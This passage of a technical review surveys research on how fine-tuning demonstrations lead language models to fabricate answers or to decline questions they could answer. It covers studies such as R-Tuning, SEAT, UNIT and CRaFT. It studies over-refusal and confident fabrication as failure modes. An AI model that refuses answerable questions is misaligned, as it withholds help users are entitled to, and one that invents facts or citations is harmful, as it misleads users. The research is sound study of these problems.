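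Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already put the idea in terms of probability. Let h be a fact that the writer knows and the model does not. The model's best imitation of the writer is an average over everything h might be:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

Drawing an answer from this average is equivalent to guessing h and then answering as confidently as someone who had looked it up. Asked for a stranger's birthday, the model would guess a date and state it as firmly as the writer stated the real one.

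The writer can also know less than the model. Gao imagines a writer who is worse at mental arithmetic than the model and so uses a calculator more often than the model needs to. A model that imitates the writer will use one just as often. A writer who honestly replies "I don't know" to a question that the model could answer teaches the model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg sees both risks when developers train one model on another's replies. The model being trained may make up answers to questions that only the other model could answer, and may say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but the other model couldn't.

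Two of Goldberg's readers objected in the comments. One argued that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, the model can learn a new fact just as it would in pretraining, and would then know the fact when it gives the answer. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT research, models hallucinated less after fine-tuning on demonstrations than before. That comparison does not separate demonstrations of familiar facts from demonstrations of unfamiliar ones, so the latter could still do harm that the other benefits of fine-tuning outweigh. The first objection is more serious, and researchers have since tested it.

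### Four combinations of knowledge

The table assumes that the writer gives the right answer when they know it and otherwise writes "I don't know".

| | The model knows | The model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The writer knows | A true answer, which teaches the model to use its knowledge | A true answer, which teaches fabrication |
| The writer does not know | "I don't know", which teaches over-refusal | "I don't know", which teaches warranted abstention |

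Take the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is in southern Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda.

Suppose a writer from Belize demonstrates the answer "Punta Gorda" to a question about an obscure district, for a model trained on a lot of text about the country. The model was already likely to give that answer, so it mainly learns to reply briefly and from memory. Now suppose the same demonstration is used for a smaller model whose training data on Belize included only that Belmopan is the national capital. This model has no basis for answering "Punta Gorda", but it can learn to answer questions about obscure districts with the name of a town. When a user later asks about a district missing from its training data, it will tend to name some town.

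A writer who has never heard of Toledo District answers a question about it with "I don't know." Training on this reply teaches the well-read model to decline a question it would have answered correctly, and it may start declining similar ones. The same reply is right for the smaller model, which doesn't know the answer either.

Mismatches between the writer's knowledge and the model's can affect many demonstrations. Suppose a writer knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, a model knows 600, and whether the writer knows an answer is unrelated to whether the model does. The model then knows 420 of the 700 answers the writer gives, and the other 280 demonstrations teach it to fabricate. It also knows 180 of the 300 answers the writer lacks, so 60% of the writer's abstentions teach it to over-refuse, the same share as if the writer had abstained at random. In practice, people and models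 both tend to know famous facts, so a writer's ignorance is a somewhat better guide to the model's than this example suggests. But it is still a poor guide for a model trained on far more text than any writer has read.

Conscientious writers can lead the model to fabricate more. If the writer looks up the 300 missing answers, no demonstrations of abstaining remain, and the number that teach fabrication rises from 280 to 400.

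### How new facts damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when demonstrations contain facts that the model lacks. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions. To estimate what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question. On the Toledo District question, for example, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

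The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with known ones. When the researchers stopped training at its best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training set was unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of it was. With the entirely unknown set, accuracy on the facts it had answered most reliably before fine-tuning dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

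Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a linear formula, where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Learning a new fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning to use a fact the model already knew raised it. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar formula with smaller effects held for types of question missing from the training set, so new facts about where places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

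This partly answers Goldberg's reader. The model did store the new facts, but it got worse at recalling the old ones. However, Schulman's argument predicts fabrication on questions the model cannot answer, and these figures mainly record errors on questions it could answer. The model answered every question before and after the extra training, so the experiment couldn't show whether it had become more willing to answer.

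Later work suggests that the lost knowledge has another cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught small models invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names made the models forget facts about real places, while the codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If a habit of answering without knowledge were the cause, both kinds of name should have led to forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly. This doesn't refute Schulman's argument, but it means the best-known experiment no longer supports it, at least as far as known facts are concerned.

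### What a model falls back on

Gekhman and colleagues also ran a version closer to Schulman's concern, replacing the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions for the training set in which half the questions were unknown, calculated from their coverage and selective accuracy.

| Label on unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
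|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped at the best point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the best point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

When training stopped at the best point, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and seven right ones. Some of those seven may have been lucky guesses, but others were probably over-refusals. With longer training, selective accuracy stayed at 61.8%, so the damage was smaller than with true answers.

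Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. A model cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can reduce its error by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Let Q be a single guess that the model uses for all of them, and let s₁ to sₙ be the answers that the writers gave. Training favours the Q that minimises

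−Σ log Q(sᵢ)

The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar demonstrations. The model therefore falls back on abstaining if those demonstrations all end in "I don't know", and on naming a town if they end in a variety of town names.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

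They then compared three sets of demonstrations on trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers made more errors as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions abstained more often instead. A third model, trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels but with no link to what it knew, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its training set resembles one written by a person whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. The result shows that adding "I don't know" demonstrations is not enough if they are attached to the wrong questions.

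Kang and colleagues' study is the best direct support for Schulman's argument, because they changed the answers in unfamiliar demonstrations and observed how the model replied to unfamiliar questions. But they tested only one older model, on questions of the same kind as the training questions. They also leave open what happens when a question is partly familiar, as many real ones are.

The same mismatch can affect a model that grades answers. Kang and colleagues trained one grader on replies from GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that the grader could not check, and it learned to give high marks to unfamiliar claims. They trained another on replies from the model it was built on, which usually got unfamiliar subjects wrong, so this grader learned to mark unfamiliar claims down. When they used the graders to train models to write short biographies, 53% of the claims were true with the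 GPT-3.5 grader and 64% with the other, compared with 47% after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. For plots of books and films, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%.

### Losing the ability to abstain

Most developers now start from a model that already abstains, and then fine-tune it on their own material. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, tested whether such models still abstain after fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B three sets of new facts, two of them invented and one taken from news stories published after the models' training. They then asked questions that neither model could answer, and had people judge whether the replies admitted ignorance.

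After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, both models had memorised the new facts perfectly, but neither ever said it didn't know an answer. Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama replied that it was not aware of any death Farrell had announced that day. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

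SEAT is a fine-tuning method meant to prevent this. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights. It also copies each training example, replaces the name of the person or thing it concerns with an invented one, and penalises the model for treating the copy differently than it did before fine-tuning. After learning where Maria was born, the model should still say it doesn't know where an invented person was born.

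| Method | Score on new facts | Replies admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 99.5–100% | 0–15% |
| Mixing in other data to prevent forgetting | 99–100% | 49–81% |
| SEAT | 98.7–100% | 95–100% |

Both parts of the method helped. In one of the Llama tests, the altered copies alone preserved abstention on 63% of the questions, freezing alone on 81%, and the two together on 95%. With SEAT, the models still recalled about 99% of ordinary facts, so they were not declining everything.

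The result is close to what Schulman predicted, since true demonstrations of new facts turned models that abstained into models that fabricated. But the newness of the facts may not be the whole reason. The training examples also contained no abstentions, so the models may have learned to answer every question. Fine-tuning on familiar facts in the same format would help separate these explanations. The tests were also severe, because the models trained until they had almost memorized the new material, which was less varied than an assistant's usual training data.

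### Unfamiliar claims in long answers

A long answer can mix facts that the model knows with facts that it doesn't, so labelling the whole answer "I don't know" would discard the facts it knows. One demonstration in LIMA, a well-known set of carefully written examples, supports a claim about brain cells by citing "(Klämbt, 2009)". A model that has never seen that paper can learn from this to add citations that look right.

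Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, propose two remedies, UNIT-cut and UNIT-ref. Both split each demonstration into claims, estimate the model's uncertainty about each, and treat the quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty as unfamiliar. UNIT-cut rewrites the demonstration without the unfamiliar claims, while UNIT-ref keeps the demonstration and adds a list of them.

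The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on varying amounts of LFRQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions, with and without LIMA. They asked the models to write 500 biographies and to describe 500 subjects that have no Wikipedia page. They measured selective accuracy as the share of claims that were true. As a rough equivalent of coverage, they had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more informative, regardless of whether the answers were true.

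UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons, by between 1 and 21 percentage points. When Llama trained on all of LFRQA, the share rose from 50% to 71% in biographies and from 74% to 89% in the other descriptions. But Llama's answers became less informative in every comparison. Qwen's truthfulness improved less, but its answers became less informative in only 5 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because less of the material is unfamiliar to a stronger model. These changes occurred within three passes through the data, so stopping early may be less safe than the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest.

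UNIT-ref left the main part of the answers about as truthful and informative as ordinary fine-tuning did, so false claims remained and the answers' usefulness depends on the warnings. The warnings were weak. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left alone. Flagging at random scores 50% on this measure, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. A model that flags 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score 54%, and a reader would learn little from its list of flagged claims.

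The models were better at flagging claims they were uncertain about, scoring 57% to 72%. But uncertainty was a poor guide to whether a claim was false. Even when the researchers applied the uncertainty measure directly with the best possible cut-off, the score for false claims rarely exceeded 65%. Better training could therefore improve the warnings only modestly unless the measure of what the model knows also gets better.

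### When a model has to learn something new

If demonstrations must never go beyond the model's knowledge, they can't teach it new facts. For example, removing unfamiliar facts or replacing them with "I don't know" doesn't help a hospital that wants an assistant to learn its new procedures.

Gekhman and colleagues mostly accept this restriction. Their results suggest that models should acquire facts in pretraining and learn to use them in fine-tuning, and they report that Meta followed this approach when it fine-tuned Llama 3. Stopping early is safe only as long as the model hasn't learned the new facts, so it doesn't answer the objection. UNIT-cut has the same limitation. UNIT-ref keeps the new facts but trains the model to doubt them, which is counterproductive if the developer wants the model to state them confidently.

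SEAT answers the objection more directly, since its models learned nearly all the new facts and still abstained on others. Kaplan and colleagues similarly preserved a model's old knowledge while teaching it new facts. They first trained the model on familiar facts only, then taught it new ones while penalising it for moving away from its earlier predictions. Its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned almost as many new facts. They also tested the method on Alpaca, a set of demonstrations written by an OpenAI model. Schulman had predicted that small models would hallucinate more after training on such data. A small model's factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, but only 1.7 points with the penalty.

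The mix and order of the training data also matter. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught models about invented people's birth years, death years, degrees and universities. When every example of one type, such as university, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of that type in the training set reduced this loss, as did adding a few known facts near the end of training. A hospital could therefore mix familiar procedures with new ones.

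Kaplan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues tested whether models still recalled old facts after these remedies, and only Shen and colleagues tested whether models still admitted ignorance. A developer who wants a model to keep both abilities would need to test for both.

Developers can also avoid the mismatch by putting the new fact in the prompt. Goldberg argues that demonstrations are safe when the answer comes from a text that the model can see, because the writer and the model then have the same information. The hospital could attach the relevant procedure to each question and demonstrate answers that use it. But Gao warns that writers rarely notice everything they rely on. A nurse may write an answer that also depends on knowing how the ward works, which the attached page doesn't explain. The model would then learn to guess the missing part without showing in its reply that it had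 guessed.

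## Choosing which questions get an abstaining demonstration

What a writer doesn't know is a poor guide to what a model doesn't know, so developers can test the model on each question and use the results to decide whether the demonstration should answer or abstain.

### The labelling procedure

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers. Several studies use TriviaQA, a set of tens of thousands of trivia questions with short answers.
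2. Ask the model each question several times, often ten, at a setting that adds some randomness so that its answers can vary.
3. Mark each answer against the known one.
4. Set a cut-off, which is the lowest share of right answers at which the model counts as knowing the answer.
5. Write the demonstrations. A question below the cut-off gets "I don't know". Any other question gets a right answer, usually one that the model gave itself.

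Reusing the model's own answers keeps the demonstrations within its knowledge, so they don't teach it new facts by accident.

Inaccurate marking can lead to the wrong questions being chosen. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares two marking methods with a human annotator's judgments. Marking by exact match with the known answer agreed with the annotator on 63% of replies in one set and 71% in another, while marking by a second language model agreed on 93% and 94%. A small Llama model got no right answers in five attempts on 67% of general-knowledge questions when marked by exact match, but on only 48% when marked by the second model. Exact matching would therefore have added "I don't know" to many questions that the model had answered correctly in other words.

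The answer key can also be wrong. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from TriviaQA, where the keyed answer is that Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, although there is no conclusive evidence that he was. A model that points out the lack of evidence in all ten of its answers is marked wrong every time.

### Three questions and two cut-offs

Suppose a model is asked three questions ten times each and gets them right 0, 3 and 9 times. The table shows what happens if the model learns its labels perfectly and is then asked each question ten more times, assuming that training doesn't change how often it is right when it answers.

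| Right answers in ten samples | Cut-off of 0.1 | Cut-off of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abstains: avoids 10 wrong answers | Abstains: avoids 10 wrong answers |
| 3 | Answers: 3 right, 7 wrong | Abstains: avoids 7 wrong answers, loses 3 right ones |
| 9 | Answers: 9 right, 1 wrong | Abstains: avoids 1 wrong answer, loses 9 right ones |

The low cut-off leaves eight fabrications, seven of them on the question the model usually gets wrong. The high cut-off leaves none but causes twelve over-refusals, nine of them on the question the model nearly always gets right. A cut-off of 0.5 would give nine right answers and one wrong one, and would replace three right answers with abstentions. The best choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

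With only ten samples, luck can also affect the result, especially at the extremes. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten samples and so failing a cut-off of 1.0. If it is right only 5% of the time, it has the same chance of getting at least one answer right and passing a cut-off of 0.1. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random would pass the 0.1 cut-off 94% of the time.

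### How the method developed

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once. They kept the true answer in every demonstration and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This teaches the model to attach a warning rather than to abstain, though a developer can withhold the answers marked unsure. Asking once doesn't show whether the model always gets a question right or happened to get it right that time.

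They also tested a version that needs no answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and measures how much they disagree:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. The value of u is 0 if all ten samples agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2.30 if they all differ. The half of the questions with the highest u get "I am unsure". In 8 of 12 comparisons, this version was better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. But this method marks half the questions as unsure no matter how accurate the model is, so a strong model would be trained to express doubt on some questions it reliably answers correctly.

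Yang and colleagues used ten samples and a cut-off of 0.1 to label 8,000 TriviaQA questions for Llama 2 Chat 13B. They compared three kinds of demonstration:

- "Absolute" demonstrations contain either a right answer or an apology for not being able to answer.
- "Confidence" demonstrations also state how confident the model should be, based on its share of right answers. For example, the answer to a question that it got right nine times out of ten might begin "I'm about 90% confident".
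- "Multisample" demonstrations use all ten samples and replace each wrong one with an apology. A question with three right answers therefore appears ten times, with three answers and seven abstentions.

Yang and colleagues measured the results by comparing the model before and after training. Their prudence score covers questions that it did not answer correctly either before or after, and gives the share that it now declines. Their over-conservativeness score covers questions that it answered correctly before training:

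prudence = now declined / (now declined + now wrong)

over-conservativeness = now declined / all previously right

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that never abstains, always abstains or abstains at random scores 50%, so only a score above 50% shows that the model abstains more on the questions it gets wrong.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
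|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 50% | 74% |
| Prompt that permits abstaining | 34% | 13% | 61% | 65% |
| Absolute | 48% | 10% | 69% | 71% |
| Confidence, in words | 59% | 11% | 74% | 73% |
| Multisample | 68% | 16% | 76% | 69% |

The methods that used the share of right answers as well as the cut-off did better. With a cut-off of 0.1, the absolute method treats a question with one right answer in ten the same as a question with ten right answers in ten, which may be why its model still answered about half of the questions it got wrong.

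Multiple-choice questions showed the same weakness more clearly. After Yang and colleagues added 284 of them to the training set, prudence on these questions reached only 15% with confidence in words, but 79% with multisample. This may be because a single lucky guess is enough to pass the cut-off, while multisample still turns every wrong guess into an abstention. The multisample model also declined 45% of the multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly.

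In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose the opposite cut-off. They counted Llama 2 Chat 7B as knowing an answer only if all ten samples were right, as they were for 45% of the TriviaQA test questions. After fine-tuning, the model answered 29% of the questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, and declined the other 65%. It declined 84% of the questions below the cut-off, but also 43% of those it had got right in all ten samples. The absolute method led to much less abstention on both known and unknown questions. The different cut-offs probably explain much of this contrast, though Yang and colleagues also used a larger model and a training set balanced between known and unknown questions.

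Cheng and colleagues reduced the over-refusals by training the model further on pairs of replies, so that it learned to prefer a right answer over "I don't know" when it knew the answer. Right answers rose from 29% to 39%, but warranted abstentions fell from 46% to 39%.

Truthfulness improved as the cut-off rose. The measure adds right answers to abstentions on questions below the cut-off, so it may have risen partly because a higher cut-off makes more abstentions count as correct. With a cut-off of 1.0, a model that declined every question would score 55%, compared with 75% for the fine-tuned model.

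They also tested whether labels made for one model suit another. When they trained Llama on labels made for Mistral 7B, its right answers fell from 29% to 18%, and with labels made for Baichuan2 7B, to 9%. Over-refusals rose from 19% of all questions to 28% and 36%, respectively. Those sets also contained more abstentions, so some of the harm may have come from the number of abstentions rather than from attaching them to the wrong questions.

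Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers had Llama 3 write factual questions about snippets of text, so they did not need an existing question set. They then sampled its answers and had Llama 3 judge how informative these were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the demonstration. Requiring consistent errors works much like a cut-off near zero, so it favours answering.

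An assistant that looks up documents needs a different test, because a document may help it answer a question it could not answer from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore labels each question by whether the model can answer it with the retrieved text in its prompt.

### Weighting examples by knowledge

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, uses the share of right answers to decide how strongly the model should learn from each example. The researchers ask each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and calculate

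weight = (right answers out of five + 1) / 6

Each example's weight multiplies its contribution to the training error. The weight is 1 for a question the model always gets right and 1/6 for one it never gets right. Every demonstration contains the true answer, and if none of the model's sampled answers was right, the demonstration ends with a special marker that means "I don't know". The low weight should limit the harm from training on facts the model doesn't know.

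The researchers compared this method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2 3B, using the same marker for both. The table shows how often each trained model attached the marker to right and wrong answers.

| Test | Right answers flagged, R-Tuning | Right answers flagged, weighted | Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, general knowledge | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
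| MedQA, medicine | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ, science | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

Weighting greatly reduced false alarms, but the model also gave many more wrong answers without a warning. A rough way to compare the models is to subtract the share of right answers flagged from the share of wrong answers flagged. On this measure, the weighted method did better on general knowledge (45 points against 39) and medicine (30 against 14), but worse on science (19 against 29). A fairer comparison would adjust both models to flag the same number of answers.

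Better labels accounted for much of the fall in false alarms. On HaluEval, the model flagged 50% of its right answers with R-Tuning, 22% with the new labels but equal weights, and 11% with both the new labels and weighting. Accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, by at most two percentage points on any of the three tests.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Sampling finds questions that a particular model can't answer, but people have to read the questions to identify those that nobody can answer, because these have no right answer to check the samples against. Examples about future events go out of date. For example, a question about who won the 2030 World Cup will have an answer once the final is over.

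The demonstrations should also vary with the reason the assistant can't answer the question as asked. If a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the assistant should say that he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect, because "I don't know" doesn't correct the false premise. If a question lacks a necessary fact, the assistant should ask for it, and if an event hasn't happened yet, the assistant should say that.

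Examples chosen only because a model doesn't know the answer may not teach it to recognise questions that nobody can answer. On SelfAware, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the knowledge-weighted model attached its "I don't know" marker to 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Many of its abstentions on answerable questions may be justified, since a small model lacks many answers, but it missed most of the unanswerable ones. It did better on two other tests, flagging about 67% of the unanswerable questions and about half of the answerable ones.

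R-Tuning's high refusal rates on unanswerable questions don't show whether its models could tell such questions from answerable ones. Zhang and colleagues reported that the models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions on three tests of unanswerable questions, including SelfAware. In the later comparison, the R-Tuning model flagged 87% of SelfAware's answerable questions as uncertain, compared with 78% of its unanswerable ones.

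Unfamiliar names may make some unanswerable questions easier to spot. Cheng and colleagues' model declined 98% of questions about invented entities, though its training examples came only from TriviaQA. Without this training, the model still declined 92% when a prompt told it to admit ignorance. A question about a familiar subject lacks this clue, even if nobody can answer it.

A training set therefore needs its own examples of false premises, missing information and future events, preferably each paired with a similar question that has an answer. For example, a question about medicine for a dog that omits the dog's weight could appear alongside the same question with the weight included. The pair could train the model to check whether the weight is given instead of declining every question about medicine for dogs.

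### When a model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace ten times out of ten. The answers all agree, so the version of R-Tuning without an answer key would label the question "I am sure". An answer key corrects the label, because none of the answers is right and so the question falls below any cut-off. But the model may still fail to learn from the corrected label.

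Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by having models complete short factual statements. They distinguished two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete a statement about her birthplace with "Portland". Completing the same statement about Obama with "Chicago" is a different kind of error, because the model has learned a strong association between him and the city where he built his career. To separate the two, they blocked the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than they did on average for right answers.

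In Llama 3 8B, 16% of the errors were of this kind. This supports Yang and colleagues' assumption that a model that gets a general-knowledge question wrong is more likely to be making something up than repeating a false belief. But the share was about 29% for the most popular third of subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and users probably ask about popular subjects more often.

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 refusals. When the refusals replaced errors with no basis, the model declined 82% of new questions where it had made such errors. It declined only 28% of questions with associated errors, about the same as the 30% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When the refusals replaced associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions with errors of that kind.

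For such questions, the demonstration may need to give the right answer rather than "I don't know". That teaches the model a new fact, so the developer would have to protect its existing knowledge and its tendency to abstain. The Llama 3 developers also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, which doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes.

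### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes while it processes a question, to predict whether the model's answer will be right. If probes were reliable enough, they could replace some of the repeated sampling.

Cheang and colleagues measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. On Llama, their probes did so 91% to 93% of the time for errors with no basis, but only 58% to 69% of the time for associated errors. They conclude that the signals show whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. Probes therefore add little for associated errors, which sampling without an answer key also fails to catch.

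Unanswerable questions raise a different problem, because a model may register that something is wrong and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined this in ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They looked at the scores that a model gives to possible next words just before it begins its reply, and calculated

margin = highest score for a word that starts an answer − highest score for a word that starts an abstention

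A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions these were, but 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each component and training the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, and noted which ones did not move easily. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in the model's earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Making the answering components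 ten times stronger nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were made a thousand times stronger.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components. It correctly decided whether to answer or abstain 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. It also did better than the margin on two sets of questions that it had not trained on. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so their results don't show whether the same components could predict wrong answers to answerable questions.

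If doubt often has too little effect before a reply begins, a demonstration might work better when the model answers first and then judges its answer. The knowledge-weighted study offers some evidence for this. On HaluEval, the model attached the "I don't know" marker to 27% of its right answers when the marker came at the start of the reply, and to 11% when it came at the end. Flagged answers were also more likely to be wrong when the marker came at the end. Nobody has tested whether the components that Nguyen and colleagues found cause this difference.

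## How abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

Even when developers choose the abstaining demonstrations carefully, a model can learn to decline too often, as Cheng and colleagues' model did. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces such over-refusals to two kinds of conflict in the training labels, static and dynamic, and proposes a method called CRaFT to reduce both.

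### Similar questions with opposite labels

A static conflict occurs when questions that the model represents similarly have opposite labels. Suppose a developer asks a model for the capitals of two districts in Belize. The model gets Corozal right, perhaps because the capital, Corozal Town, shares the district's name, but gets Toledo wrong. The demonstration for Corozal then contains an answer and the one for Toledo contains "I don't know", although the questions differ by a single word.

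If the model can't tell a group of questions apart, it has to learn the same response probabilities for all of them. As in Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar questions, the probability of "I don't know" then comes to match the share of questions in the group with that label. If six of ten questions are labeled "I don't know", that probability is 60% for every question. A model that always gives its most likely reply will then decline all ten, including the four it could have answered.

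Zhu and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the model's internal representations of the questions. For each question labelled "I don't know", they found the most similar question labelled with an answer, and calculated

conflict rate = abstaining questions with a match above the similarity threshold / all abstaining questions

They found many conflicts even at a threshold of 0.97, where 1 means that two representations point in exactly the same direction. Their explanation is that a slight change in a representation can change which answer the model ranks first, so the model can get one question right and a similar one wrong. The model's certainty changes more gradually, so similar questions usually have similar certainty.

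### Labels that go out of date during training

A dynamic conflict occurs because the model changes during training but its labels don't. Suppose a model names Toledo's capital correctly in three attempts out of ten, and the developer labels the question "I don't know". Other demonstrations then teach the model to answer briefly from memory, which raises its success rate to seven in ten, but the old label still trains it to abstain.

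To find such questions, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of the model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They chose questions that the model already answered correctly and confidently, so that it would learn no new facts, and then retested it on the rest. Llama 3 8B had originally given the right option a probability below one half on some of the remaining questions, and that probability rose for 69% of them.

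This figure probably overstates the problem, because a rise from 10% to 12% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. On TriviaQA, only about 12% of the questions that started below 50% improved, but the researchers counted right answers in ten samples, which is too coarse a measure to detect small gains.

### What CRaFT removes, and what it gains

CRaFT leaves conflicting examples out of the training set. It discards questions that the model got wrong but improved on in rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the right answers with the highest certainty and the wrong answers with the lowest, and replaces those wrong answers with "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, certainty is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option. For open questions, it is high when ten sampled answers resemble each other.

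This selection tends to leave out confident errors, such as always giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. CRaFT therefore offers little help with the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to remove through training.

The table compares CRaFT with labels based only on whether the model was right. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the rest are abstentions or unusable replies.

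| Model and test | Right before training | Right, simple labels | Wrong, simple labels | Right, CRaFT | Wrong, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 | 41.3 | 18.3 | 38.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 43.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 53.3 | 9.6 |

CRaFT produced fewer right answers than the simple labels in all four rows, and in three of four further comparisons on tests unlike the training data. That is an awkward result for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues base their claim of improvement on a combined score. With R and W as the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ as the shares before,

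score = R − W × (R₀ / W₀)

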